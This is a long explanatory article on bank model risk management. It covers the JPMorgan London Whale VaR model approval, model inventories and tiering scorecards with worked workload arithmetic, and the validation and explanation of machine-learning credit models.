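The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the traders could not have tripled the portfolio without the new model, but this may overstate the model's importance. JPMorgan's managers had already raised a VaR limit instead of ordering the office to sell. They also let the office exceed a separate limit, on losses from changes in the price of credit protection, from January until May. By mid-April it was more than 1,000 per cent over that limit. The new model removed a warning, but managers might have responded to that warning by raising the VaR limit again.

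#### The model that the office did contest

Another JPMorgan model, run by the bank's central quantitative team, estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year, at a 99 per cent confidence level. Its estimate rose from about $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion on 22 February, but the office did not see the higher figure until March.

The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the new results looked like "garbage". Martin-Artajo disputed the size of the positions behind them, and Hagan criticized the mathematics. The head of the bank's model risk group replied that the model had not changed and that $33 billion of new positions explained the latest increase. By the time he persuaded the head of the office, the traders had made some of their most damaging trades.

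In January the same people had welcomed a model that halved their reported risk. The Federal Reserve and OCC had described this pattern in model users, but here one of the critics was a risk manager whose job was to control the traders. The eventual loss came close to the $6.3 billion estimate. That was partly luck, but the estimate had correctly shown that the portfolio could lose billions.

### Which condition failed?

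The reviewers' lack of influence was the clearest failure. They had identified the spreadsheets as a weakness before the bank used the model, and under SR 11-7 a significant deficiency was supposed to keep a model out of use or place it under very tight constraints. They had the formal power to withhold approval, but senior managers had already planned the bank's limits on the assumption that the model would be approved by the end of the month. If the reviewers had refused, the office would have gone back to a limit of $95 million with a VaR of $132 million, and someone would have had to order a sale or explain another increase in the limit.

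The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because of the pressure, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws. The reviewers worked in the risk division and not for the traders, so an examiner who looked only at reporting lines would have judged their incentives sound and missed this.

The evidence on the reviewers' competence is mixed. They found real problems, but they missed the calculation errors and did not question the fall in VaR. They had good reason to question it, because Hagan had written in October 2011 that the model's method would generally produce higher VaR figures, yet by January the office was predicting a 44 per cent fall. Comparing the two models on the same positions would have raised the question at once and required no rare skill, so haste explains the failure better than ignorance does.

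The OCC did not challenge the model at the time either. JPMorgan sent it copies of emails about the change, but the agency asked no questions. In November 2012 the OCC concluded that the bank's management of VaR models was "an unsafe and unsound banking practice", and that several of the models had not gone through proper internal review, so the problem went beyond one hurried approval. In January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC imposed formal orders on the bank, and JPMorgan Chase told investors that it was already making some of the required changes.

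The case is better evidence of what happens when a bank departs from SR 11-7 than of how well the guidance works when a bank follows it. But JPMorgan's separate review group, written findings and formal approval were not enough to keep the model from being used.

The subcommittee recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk. This would focus attention on the errors that users are least likely to report. It would also flag some good models, since a lower estimate can be more accurate. JPMorgan introduced another VaR model later in 2012, which reduced the whole bank's VaR by about 20 per cent. The subcommittee saw a pattern of lowering VaR by changing models, but the size of the reduction alone is not enough to tell whether the newest model was wrong.

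### Does review become paperwork and delay?

Critics often object that independent review produces documents and delays without improving models. JPMorgan's experience partly supports this. The Model Review Group documented the right problem and asked for a plan, which sat unfinished while the traders used the model. Anyone checking the file would have found a review, findings and an approval.

Delay also has a downside, because the bank keeps using the old model while it waits. If that model overstates risk, the bank may hold too much capital or sell positions it could safely have kept. In January 2012 the traders estimated that shrinking their portfolio would cost $590 million if the bank kept its standard model for risk-weighted assets, and perhaps as little as $100 million if it adopted theirs.

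Regulators have also moved towards the critics' position. When SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 in 2026, the Federal Reserve told its examiners that sound practices vary with a bank's risks and its use of models. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's summary, describes the new approach to organisational independence as more flexible. This suggests that the agencies thought some of the old process was not worth its cost, but the evidence is indirect, because regulators can loosen guidance for other reasons, such as a general preference for lighter supervision.

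Review becomes paperwork when reviewers lack the influence to make anyone act on their findings. A bank can fix that by giving reviewers more power or by dropping reviews that never change anything. At JPMorgan, the review did harm because it ended too soon. Even on the traders' own figures, losing the argument over models would have cost them about $490 million, less than a tenth of what the portfolio later lost.

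However, one disaster does not justify delaying every model for months. Most models affect far less money than this one did, and a bank with thousands of them does not have enough skilled reviewers to examine each so closely. A few months of parallel testing is much easier to justify for a model used to limit a $157 billion portfolio than for one that forecasts how many tellers a branch will need.

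## How do banks review thousands of models?

A bank with several thousand models cannot test each one as closely as a bond desk's VaR model, because too few people can do the work. It therefore sorts its models into risk classes called tiers. Validators might spend three months on a new model in the top tier but only four weeks on one in the bottom tier, which might then go several years without further validation. This works only if the bank's model inventory is nearly complete and the tiers are roughly right.

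### What an inventory records

An inventory entry for the VaR model would name its owner, developers and validators, and describe its data, permitted uses and known limits. It would also give its tier, the dates of its validations, any faults the validators found, and links to the documents. The consultancy PwC surveyed 65 financial institutions for its report *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2025). Of those that said what they recorded, 97 per cent kept a description of each model and 85 per cent kept its tier, but only 61 per cent kept the validators' findings. Without the findings, someone who looks up a model can see that validators reviewed it but not whether they found a fault.

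Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), a survey of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, found that small banks record an average of 30 data fields per model in their inventories and large banks 63. At 63 fields each, a bank with 3,000 models has 189,000 fields to keep up to date. About a quarter of the surveyed banks still managed their models in Microsoft Excel. PwC found simple spreadsheets mostly at institutions with fewer than 50 models, where they cause fewer problems.

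Banks also have to find their models. An analyst who builds a forecasting spreadsheet for her own team may not think of it as a model, so she may never report it. ProSight (2026), a financial-industry association, surveyed model risk staff shortly before SR 26-2 came out, and 62 per cent said their institution canvassed the whole firm every year for new models. According to Deloitte, three-quarters of banks had at least 75 per cent of their models in a formal inventory. That figure is uncertain because a bank can only guess how many models it has missed.

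Two banks with identical models can also report different totals. Suppose a bank predicts defaults on mortgages, credit cards and car loans with the same type of formula, which it fits separately to each kind of loan. It could list these as one model or three. SR 11-7 told banks to list a variant as a separate model if it warranted its own validation, and to cross-reference it to the others. The three versions here depend on different data and could fail separately, so three entries would make sense. But Deloitte notes that some banks count an entire credit rating system as one model, while others count each default model inside it.

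#### The incentive to call a tool a "non-model"

A business can avoid validation altogether if its tool does not count as a model. Banks call these tools "non-models", and many are harmless, such as a calculator that adds up the costs of running a branch. ProSight's respondents most often described them as tools that apply calculations or logic for a business purpose (72 per cent) and produce no estimates or forecasts (68 per cent).

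A developer who wants to skip several weeks of validation has a reason to describe a model as simple arithmetic. That description is true of a spreadsheet that projects next year's deposits by adding 3 per cent to this year's, but the 3 per cent is a forecast, and the bank could run short of cash if that forecast is wrong.

Tools get much more checking when banks class them as models. When ProSight asked about AI systems, 87 per cent of respondents said their institutions at least sometimes validated the systems they classed as models, while 60 per cent said they never validated those they classed as non-model tools. Part of the gap may be justified, since the non-models may be simpler or matter less. But banks do not seem to classify tools by how much they matter. When PwC asked institutions how they decided what was a model, none mentioned whether the output fed business decisions. Most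 looked at the method, and 37 per cent considered how often staff used the tool. If frequency of use is the test, a spreadsheet used once a year to set the bank's loan-loss reserves might escape review.

Banks can reduce the incentive to classify tools as non-models by keeping some control over those tools. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 60 per cent of respondents said their model risk policy or programme covered non-model tools, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. SR 26-2 has narrowed the definition of a model, so banks may remove some tools from their inventories even though the tools haven't changed.

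### How many models do banks have?

Most of the published figures come from firms that sell services or software to model risk teams. These firms have an interest in showing that inventories are large and growing. Moody's, in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, promotes its software alongside results from a survey it ran with Risk.net, a trade publication. The survey's white paper, *MRM*, describes the respondents as 79 professionals in model development, validation and risk, so several could work at the same bank. Risk.net also ran a study of 44 banks, *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), and sells access to the data. RMA (2024), an association of bank risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders.

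| Survey | When | Who answered | Models per institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 2024 | 100 risk leaders, mostly at North American banks | Mean of 175 quantitative models |
| PwC | September–December 2024 | 65 institutions, mainly banks and insurers, on several continents | 20 or fewer at 26%; more than 500 at 17% |
| Deloitte | July–September 2025 | 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa | Means of 58 (small banks), 132 (medium) and 365 (large), without the largest outliers |
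| Moody’s | January–February 2026 | 79 professionals | Fewer than 50 at many banks; more than 1,000 at about a fifth of commercial banks |
| *Model Risk Benchmarking* | 2026 | 44 banks | From 25–74 at some banks to 2,500–4,999 at one of the largest US banks |

The averages are a poor guide to the banks with the most models. Deloitte left six large banks out of its average because they had between 1,205 and 3,774 models each, and including them would roughly double the average. RMA's mean of 175 combines small banks with very large ones. Only a few of the biggest banks have thousands of models, while most banks have dozens or hundreds.

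Estimates of how fast model inventories are growing are less reliable than estimates of their size. In 2017 McKinsey's *The evolution of model risk management* said that the number of models at large institutions was rising by 10 to 25 per cent a year. McKinsey's *Model risk management 2.0 evolves to address continued uncertainty of risk-related events*, written during the recovery from the pandemic, reported much slower growth, of up to 25 per cent at US banks and 13 per cent in Europe in total since 2019. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* later reported a rise of about 31 per cent at US banks since 2021, based on the firm's own data, but gave no sample size. That is 14 per cent a year over two years, or 9 per cent a year over three.

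The more recent surveys also disagree about how much model inventories have grown. All respondents to Moody's survey reported growth over the previous two years, and between 9 and 17 per cent, depending on the type of bank, reported growth of more than 50 per cent. Deloitte found a large increase since 2023 at large banks but slight falls at small and medium ones, although it wrote in its summary that numbers had stabilised at banks of every size.

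Some of the growth in model inventories comes from models that already existed. McKinsey surveyed model risk executives at 27 North American banks in 2022, and they attributed the increase partly to mergers, which move models from one bank to another without creating any. They also mentioned major redevelopment work and a wider scope for model risk management, which can bring old tools into the inventory. Validators have to review all of these models, so their workload grows even where the models are not new.

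### How banks sort models into tiers

A model's tier combines its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk is the chance, before the bank applies any controls, that the model will be wrong or misused. It rises with complexity, poor data and uncertain assumptions. Materiality is how much an error or misuse would matter to the bank, which depends on the model's exposure (the size of what it affects) and its purpose. A simple formula that sets the bank's capital can do much more harm than a complicated model that nobody relies on.

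PwC found that 82 per cent of institutions sorted their models into tiers. Of those, 96 per cent considered materiality and 79 per cent complexity, but only 42 per cent considered how uncertain the model was. Most used a decision tree, a fixed series of questions. If the first question is whether the model feeds reports to regulators, for example, a "yes" might put the model straight into the top tier. About a quarter used a scorecard, which awards points for each factor.

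In a hypothetical scorecard, a bank rates each model's exposure, purpose, complexity and uncertainty from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Materiality is the higher of the exposure and purpose scores, so a low purpose score cannot offset a high exposure score. Inherent risk is the higher of the complexity and uncertainty scores. The bank multiplies materiality by inherent risk. A result of 6 or 9 puts the model in Tier 1, 3 or 4 in Tier 2, and 1 or 2 in Tier 3.

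| Model | Exposure | Purpose | Materiality | Complexity | Uncertainty | Inherent risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR model for the bond desk | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9: Tier 1 |
| Early repayments on a mid-sized mortgage portfolio | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4: Tier 2 |
| Number of tellers a branch will need | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2: Tier 3 |

The VaR model gets the highest score for purpose because the bank uses it for trading limits and capital. The mortgage model is a simple formula, but it relies on an assumption about how homeowners will respond to interest rates, which nobody knows precisely. The teller forecast is slightly more complicated than the mortgage formula, but a bad forecast would only cause longer queues or idle staff.

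The range of scores allowed for each factor in a scorecard can change how much that factor counts, in ways the designers may not intend. PwC's illustrative scorecard gives a weight of 40 per cent to a model's use and 30 per cent to its exposure, but it scores use as 0 or 1 and exposure as 1, 2 or 3. Going from the lowest score to the highest therefore adds 0.4 points for use and 0.6 for exposure, so exposure has more influence on the tier despite its smaller weight.

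The bank uses a model's tier to decide how often and how deeply to validate it. For the VaR model, validators might build a second model, compare the two on the same positions and test both on past crises. For the teller forecast, they might read its documentation, check the data and compare last year's forecasts with the number of customers who came in.

In practice, validation intervals vary a good deal. Half of RMA's respondents validated their highest-risk models every two years, a quarter did so every year, and the rest less often. Just over half validated moderate-risk models every three years and low-risk ones every five. SR 11-7 also called for a lighter annual review, which more than 90 per cent of respondents carried out for their highest-risk models and just over 80 per cent for the others.

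### How much work tiering saves

Suppose a bank has 3,000 models, with 20 per cent in Tier 1, 30 per cent in Tier 2 and 50 per cent in Tier 3, and validates them every one, two and three years respectively. Suppose it also adds 450 new models a year in the same proportions. The time per validation comes from McKinsey's article on "model risk management 2.0", which reports that US banks typically took 12, 6 and 4 weeks to validate a new model in Tiers 1, 2 and 3, and an average of 7, 5 and 4 weeks to revalidate it.

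| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Existing models due for validation each year | 600 | 450 | 500 | 1,550 |
| Weeks per periodic validation | 7 | 5 | 4 | |
| Review-weeks for existing models | 4,200 | 2,250 | 2,000 | 8,450 |
| New models each year | 90 | 135 | 225 | 450 |
| Weeks per initial validation | 12 | 6 | 4 | |
| Review-weeks for new models | 1,080 | 810 | 900 | 2,790 |
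| **Total review-weeks** | **5,280** | **3,060** | **2,900** | **11,240** |

If the bank instead put every model in Tier 1 and validated it yearly, the existing models would need 3,000 × 7 = 21,000 review-weeks and the new ones 450 × 12 = 5,400, for a total of 26,400. Tiering cuts that by 57 per cent. Shorter reviews for the lower tiers alone would bring the total down to 17,490, and longer intervals between reviews account for the rest of the reduction.

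McKinsey calls its figures "timelines", which suggests that review-weeks measure calendar time from the start of a validation to the end, rather than time spent working on it. They would therefore include days when the validator is waiting for a developer to answer a question or send missing data. In McKinsey's 2017 article, 76 per cent of respondents named incomplete or poor submissions as the largest barrier to their validation timelines. A bank that rejects incomplete submissions at the start could shorten its reviews without reducing the work validators do.

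Dividing the 11,240 weeks of calendar time by 52 gives an average of 216 reviews open at once, compared with 508 if the bank treated every model as Tier 1. In RMA's survey, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models. A team of that size would have about two open reviews per person if the bank used tiers, and more than four if it didn't. Those figures would double if each review needed two people, as many Tier 1 reviews might.

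The total is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes only the named item in the original example.

| Change to the example | Review-weeks a year | Reviews open at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,240 | 216 |
| Equal numbers of models in each tier, close to RMA's average | 14,133 | 272 |
| Validation every two, three and five years | 7,590 | 146 |
| European timelines from McKinsey | 16,880 | 325 |

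European banks in McKinsey's data took 11 weeks to complete the periodic validation of a Tier 1 model, compared with seven at US banks. At 600 such validations a year, the four extra weeks add 2,400 review-weeks, the largest part of the difference in the table's last row. RMA's respondents reported intervals closer to two, three and five years than to the cycle in the original example, so a typical large US bank may need fewer than 11,240 review-weeks. The table leaves out annual reviews, which the bank would still have to do.

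A validation team with enough people for its average workload over the year can still be far too small in the months before a deadline. An older Risk.net article, *Model validators squeezed by stress test deadlines*, reported that strict deadlines for regulators' stress tests were preventing banks from properly validating the models used in them.

Growth in the number of models is harder to manage. If the bank in the example retired no models and kept adding 15 per cent a year, its review workload would double in five years. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that the annual number of validations at European banks rose by more than 10 per cent in the past year, and that about 80 per cent of banks expected more models to need validation in the next. *Model Risk Benchmarking* describes model risk teams taking on more AI work without more resources.

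Banks say they do not have enough people. RMA's largest banks had an average of 115 validators and wanted 18 more. In ProSight's 2026 survey, respondents at banks of all sizes said they were short of staff, most wanted more support staff as well as validators, and 69 per cent named cost as a barrier to expanding validation. Managers in most departments would say they need more staff, so this is only weak evidence that shortages are harming reviews, and a count of overdue validations would be more convincing.

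Banks can also reduce the load by having fewer models. *New BoE rules could force banks to cull multiplying models* reports warnings that a broad definition of a model in new Bank of England rules would create so much extra validation work that banks might have to cut back on models. That could be useful where a bank has several models doing nearly the same job, but less so if staff replaced the retired models with guesses or unreported spreadsheets.

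### Are validators spending their time on the right models?

Many validators think they spend too much time on models that hardly matter. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, an article from Risk.net's 2026 study, reports complaints that banks were using scarce staff for this work. In the worked example, Tier 3 takes up 2,900 review-weeks, about a quarter of the total. The annual review adds to this. Even at one day per model, 1,500 Tier 3 models would occupy six or seven people all year.

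These complaints come from people who would have less work if banks reviewed fewer models, but the arithmetic supports them. The surveys do not show how many serious faults reviews of low-risk models find, which would be the best test of whether those reviews are excessive. Almost 90 per cent of RMA's respondents had found problems through annual reviews, though most said this happened less than half the time, and RMA did not break the answers down by tier.

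ProSight reports that nearly a third of institutions did not validate their lowest-risk models on a fixed schedule. In the same summary, it also reports that about 30 per cent did not validate them, which is a much stronger claim. Ending scheduled validation of existing Tier 3 models would save the bank in the example 2,000 review-weeks a year, or 18 per cent of its load.

McKinsey's recent European survey describes a compromise in which banks validate lower-tier models in response to a trigger, such as a fall in accuracy or a change in use. This avoids reviewing stable models every three years. But someone has to notice the trigger and report it, and that person may not want a validation. When Deloitte asked who monitored models, 30 per cent of banks said the owner and another 30 per cent said the developer, either of whom could decide not to report a month of slightly worse results.

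Banks may be doing too little to prepare for the failure of their most important models. *Model Risk Benchmarking* reports that many banks do not document failure plans for Tier 1 models. Banks validated models well before use, but they often improvised when a model breached its limits, even at some large lenders. A failure plan for a VaR model would define what counts as failure, name someone with the power to withdraw the model, and identify a replacement. Without a plan, traders and risk managers would have to make these decisions while the desk was losing money.

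Other surveys also suggest that banks find it hard to switch a model off. In ProSight's survey, only 40 per cent said their institution would suspend a model after a review found a sufficiently severe problem. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) covers a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals about AI. In that survey, 34 per cent named procedures for switching off a model as the area where their bank was least prepared, and 38 per cent named reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates these findings, because a bank can have a procedure and still consider it weak. However, more than a third could not say with confidence that their bank had a way to switch off its AI models.

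This may be partly because banks use tiers mostly to guide validation. In PwC's survey, 79 per cent of institutions with tiers used them to set how often they validated a model, but only 42 per cent used them to strengthen other safeguards, such as documentation, data checks and corrections to the design. A bank could fix this with fairly little extra work by requiring a written failure plan before it approves any Tier 1 model. The bank in the worked example has only 90 new Tier 1 models a year, and its validators already spend 12 weeks on each.

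### Who chooses the tier?

An owner saves a lot of time by getting a model into a lower tier. In the worked example, a Tier 1 model takes seven weeks of review a year, while a Tier 3 model takes four weeks every three years, or about 1.3 a year. A new model would also come into use eight weeks sooner.

If owners fill in the scorecard themselves, they may be able to move a model into a lower-risk tier by changing only one answer. The mortgage model above is in Tier 2 because its uncertainty scores 2. If the owner decides that borrowers are predictable and scores it 1, the result falls from 4 to 2 and the model moves to Tier 3. Exposure is harder to understate, because anyone can look up the size of the mortgage portfolio in the bank's accounts. Uncertainty is a matter of opinion, and the owner usually knows more about the model than anyone who might disagree.

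The owner is often not very independent of the developer, either. Deloitte found that banks had separated the two roles in only 48 per cent of cases, and that the owner most often came from the development team. A developer who is confident in a model may score its uncertainty too low without intending to avoid review.

Validators can set or check a model's tier, but overworked validators, like model owners, benefit from a lower tier because it means less work. If the owner and the validator both prefer Tier 3, neither has a reason to argue for Tier 1. Internal auditors could look for tiers set too low by rescoring a random sample of models using figures from the accounts. They would learn most from models that scored just below a tier boundary, since a large cluster there would suggest that people had chosen the tier first and adjusted the scores to fit.

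There is little direct evidence on how often owners deliberately understate their models' risk. RMA's respondents divided their models almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk. If owners routinely understated risk, one would expect fewer models in the high-risk group. But the even split might mean that examiners had pushed banks to be cautious, or that banks had set their boundaries to produce three groups of similar size.

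### Tiers that go out of date

A model's tier can become outdated if the bank uses the model more heavily or for a different purpose after scoring it. If a mortgage portfolio grows by 40 per cent a year, it will be 2.7 times as large after three years, when a Tier 3 model in the example would next be due for validation. Even an annual check can be too infrequent. The net notional value of the portfolio behind JPMorgan's London Whale losses tripled in the first three months of 2012.

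A change of purpose is easier to miss, because the model and the accounts can stay the same. Suppose managers start using the teller forecast to decide which branches to close. An error could now lead to people losing their jobs and the bank losing customers, but the model will stay in Tier 3 unless someone tells the people who keep the inventory.

McKinsey similarly argues that a single tier for an AI model, which a bank may reuse for many tasks or change frequently, can understate the risk of the model's most important use. It recommends a tier for each use instead. The teller forecast would then have one entry for staffing and another for branch closures. This is more accurate, but it makes the inventory longer, and someone has to score every new use. A bank could save work by keeping one tier per model and setting it by the riskiest use, but it would then review some minor uses more closely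 than they need.

Grant Thornton's *Model risk*, a consultancy's guide, says regulators expect banks to review their model tiers periodically. Much of this review does not need a validator. If the inventory takes exposure figures directly from the bank's accounts, software can flag a model whose exposure has passed the boundary for its tier. A person has to report new uses of a model, so banks could ask every model owner once a year to list the decisions that depend on the model. The 62 per cent of institutions in ProSight's survey that already canvass the firm annually could add this question.

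### When many small models share the same mistake

Banks assign models to tiers one at a time, which can hide a large risk spread over many small models. Suppose 200 Tier 3 models, each due for at most a light review, all use the same forecast of house prices. Each affects only $20 million of lending, but together they affect $4 billion. If the forecast is too optimistic, all 200 will be wrong in the same direction at the same time.

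The size of the combined error depends on how closely the individual errors move together. Let *n* be the number of models, *σ* the standard deviation of each model's error (roughly, its typical size) and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of any two models. The standard deviation of the total error is:

σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Suppose each of the 200 models has a typical error of $1 million. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and many cancel out, so the typical total is about $14 million. If all the models are wrong by the same amount, *ρ* is 1 and the total is $200 million. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 gives about $65 million, more than four times the figure for independent errors. A bank that judges the models separately will see 200 errors of $1 million in all three cases.

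Finding these connections is one of the main reasons to keep a single inventory for the whole firm. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, quoted by PwC, expects such an inventory to help banks identify direct and indirect dependencies between models. If every entry lists the model's data sources and any other models that feed it, a risk manager can search for every model that uses the house-price forecast. In PwC's survey, 14 per cent of institutions had only separate inventories for particular departments, regions or functions, which makes that search much harder. A search will also miss models if one department records the source as "house prices" and another records the supplier's name.

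Once a bank has found a shared forecast, it can list the forecast as a separate model and give it the combined exposure of everything that relies on it. On the scorecard above, $4 billion of lending might score 3 for exposure. The forecast is also uncertain enough to score at least 2, so it would go into Tier 1. Validators could then examine it thoroughly once, which would do more good than checking it briefly in 200 separate reviews.

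A shared assumption is harder to find than a shared data source. The developers of all 200 models may have used data from different cities but from the same ten years of rising prices. The models would then share a weakness even though no two inventory entries listed the same source. To find it, a validator would have to compare the periods covered by the data for many models at once, including models not due for review for another three years.

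## How do machine-learning models strain validation?

Banks use tiers to decide how much time to spend on each model, but validators still need tests that work. People building a traditional credit score choose a few dozen inputs and decide how each one enters the formula. With a machine-learning model, they choose the data and a learning algorithm, which determines which inputs matter and how to combine them. The resulting model may be more accurate, but it can use hundreds or thousands of inputs in ways nobody planned.

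In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 67 per cent of banks used AI or machine learning in their models, up from 56 per cent in 2023. Of those banks, 58 per cent used it to detect fraud or money laundering or to check customers' identities, and 36 per cent used it for credit decisions. Some banks may have counted generative systems, which produce text and need different tests.

### Checking a design that nobody chose

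A validator can ask the developer of a traditional model why it includes each input. The developer might answer that people who use most of their credit limit are often short of money, and the validator can compare that with research and experience. The developer of a machine-learning model may only be able to answer that the input improved the predictions. For example, a fraud model might treat purchases at 3 a.m. as risky only if the customer has recently changed phones, which could reflect how thieves behave or be an accident of the data. A model with 652 inputs has 212,226 pairs that could interact in this way, plus all the larger groups.

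Validators therefore have to find out which relationships the model uses and then judge whether they make sense. This is a weaker check than starting from a theory, because people can usually think of a reason for a pattern they have already seen. If the model had treated purchases at 3 a.m. as safe, someone could have explained that night-shift workers shop then.

Banks can also rule out some implausible relationships before training. A monotonicity constraint makes predicted risk move in only one direction as an input rises, so an extra missed payment can never improve an applicant's score. The constraint also prevents the model from learning real patterns that change direction. For instance, customers who never use their cards might be riskier than those who use them a little, but a model whose predicted risk can only rise with card use would miss this.

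Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, also recommend comparing a complex model with simpler ones. Suppose a complex credit model correctly ranks a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter in 86 pairs out of 100, and a simple one does so in 85. The bank must then decide whether one more correct pair justifies a model that is much harder to check. It may for a large card portfolio, where small improvements save a lot of money.

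Comparing a complex model with a simple one is fair only if someone has tried to make the simple model good. A developer who prefers the complex model has little reason to do that, so validators should build the simple model themselves or check how much work the developer put into it.

### Explaining a finished model

Lenders also need explanations for their customers. US law requires them to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) by FinRegLab, a non-profit organisation that tests financial technology. Many lenders use software that estimates which inputs drive a finished model's predictions.

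SHAP, a common method for explaining a model's predictions, credits each input with its average effect on the prediction. If a model predicts a 4 per cent chance of default for an average applicant and 12 per cent for an applicant with late mortgage payments and a large mortgage, SHAP divides the difference of 8 percentage points among the applicant's inputs.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted chance of default |
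|---|---|
| Neither fact | 4% |
| Late payments only | 7% |
| Large mortgage only | 5% |
| Both facts | 12% |

Late payments add 3 points without the mortgage information and 7 points with it, so SHAP assigns them the average, 5 points. The mortgage adds 1 point without the late-payment information and 5 points with it, so SHAP assigns it 3. The two figures add up to the full 8-point rise, but they do not show that only 4 of those points come from the two facts separately and the other 4 from their combination. FinRegLab uses a similar mortgage example and notes that existing tools cannot directly identify such interactions inside complex models.

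The exact calculation requires a prediction for every combination of inputs. For 652 inputs that is about 10^196 combinations, so the software tries only a sample, and different sampling choices can give different explanations. The software also has to fill in the inputs it leaves out, usually with values drawn at random. Some versions change an applicant's debt without changing the ratio of debt to income, and so test the model on combinations of values that no real applicant could have.

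In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested how well explanation tools work. Using credit-bureau records of more than 600,000 people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012, they built four models to predict serious delinquency within two years: a logistic regression (a traditional statistical formula), a small neural network, and two complex models that used all 652 inputs. Seven companies applied their tools to the models, and the researchers added several open-source tools, including SHAP.

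In the study's model-risk tests, each company named the ten inputs that most influenced each model's overall behaviour. Nobody knew which inputs were the correct ones, so the researchers changed the named inputs in a favourable direction and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They then did the same with inputs chosen at random and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones. A useful tool should identify inputs that change the predictions more than either comparison group does.

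Some tools passed this test, but others did no better than random choice. The best and worst tools differed most on the complex models, where banks most need help. No tool was best at every task. The more reliable tools tended to give similar results, especially after the researchers grouped related inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. This suggests validators should look at groups of inputs and not rely too heavily on the exact order of a top-ten list.

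The companies also received data from a later or earlier period than the training data and had to explain why a model's behaviour had changed. Only four of the seven attempted this. Some tools could explain much of the change, and tools with access to a sample of the new data did no better than those without it.

The study shows that a bank should test an explanation tool before relying on it, but it deliberately doesn't rank the companies' products. A bank can run the same comparison with random inputs on its own models. A tool that passes may still give incomplete explanations, since the test only shows that the inputs the tool names matter more than the other inputs tested.

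### Building a model that people can read

Sudjianto and Zhang argue that banks can avoid much of this problem by choosing models whose workings people can inspect directly. *Machine Learning in Finance*, a 2021 survey of the field, had called all machine-learning models "essentially black boxes", but that is too sweeping. One readable design splits each prediction into separate parts:

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

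Here g₀ is the average prediction, each gⱼ is the effect of one input, and each gⱼₖ is the extra effect of two inputs together. In the mortgage example, the 4 points that SHAP divided between late payments and a large mortgage would appear as a separate term. A validator can plot every term and check whether its shape is plausible. Developers allow only a few of the possible pairs to keep the number of plots manageable, so the model will miss patterns that involve other pairs or three inputs at once.

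A second design is a neural network made of simple units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides applicants into groups and applies a linear formula within each. The software can report the exact formula behind any decision, rather than an estimate. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021), by the same two researchers, applies this approach to home lending and claims that it allows a check of conceptual soundness equivalent to the one for linear regression.

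That claim holds for a single applicant but is too strong for the whole model. A linear regression with 652 inputs has 652 weights to check, while a network with 1,000 regions would have 652,000. An exact formula can also be wrong if the training data contain an error. A readable model makes the error easier to find, but someone still has to recognise it.

The two researchers also have an interest in this approach. When they published their 2024 paper, Sudjianto worked partly for H2O.ai, one of the companies in FinRegLab's test, and Zhang worked for Wells Fargo. Blattner and her colleagues did not test whether readable models were easier to manage than complex models with explanation tools. Still, there is a good case for trying a readable design first for a Tier 1 credit model, because the bank can measure how much accuracy it gives up but not what an unreliable explanation might hide.

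### Picking the best of many candidates

Developers of machine-learning models usually train many candidates, varying the inputs and the settings that control learning (hyperparameters), and keep the one that scores best. The highest score is partly luck, so it makes the chosen model look better than it is.

Suppose every candidate would correctly classify 80 per cent of borrowers in the long run, and the developers test each on 1,000 borrowers. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the expected best score is as follows.

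| Candidates tried | Average score of the winner | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 80% |

In practice the exaggeration is smaller, because candidates tested on the same borrowers make many of the same mistakes. It also shrinks with more data. With 100,000 test borrowers, the best of 100 candidates would appear only about 0.3 points better than it is. A large card business can mostly ignore this effect, but a bank that lends to companies may have only a few hundred defaults.

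The usual remedy is to hold back a final set of data that developers never see, and test only the chosen model on it. This stops working if developers revise the model after a bad result and test it on the same data again. Each repeat makes it more likely that a model will pass by chance, so validators should hold the data themselves and record how often anyone has used it.

Validators can also review the search itself. They need to know how many candidates the developers tried, which settings they varied, and how they chose the final model. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper from the same project, points out that automated search software can often produce a more complete record of its procedure than a person who picked inputs by hand over several months. The record will still be incomplete if a developer ran the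 whole search five times and submitted only the last log.

In the same project, automated searches found credit models that offered different trade-offs between accuracy and racial disparities in approvals. A developer who keeps only the most accurate model makes that trade-off without showing anyone the alternatives. Randomness in training can also affect who gets a loan. Sudjianto and Zhang advise retraining with different random starting points to see whether performance stays the same. Validators should also compare individual decisions, because two models can both be right 80 per cent of the time but reject different people.

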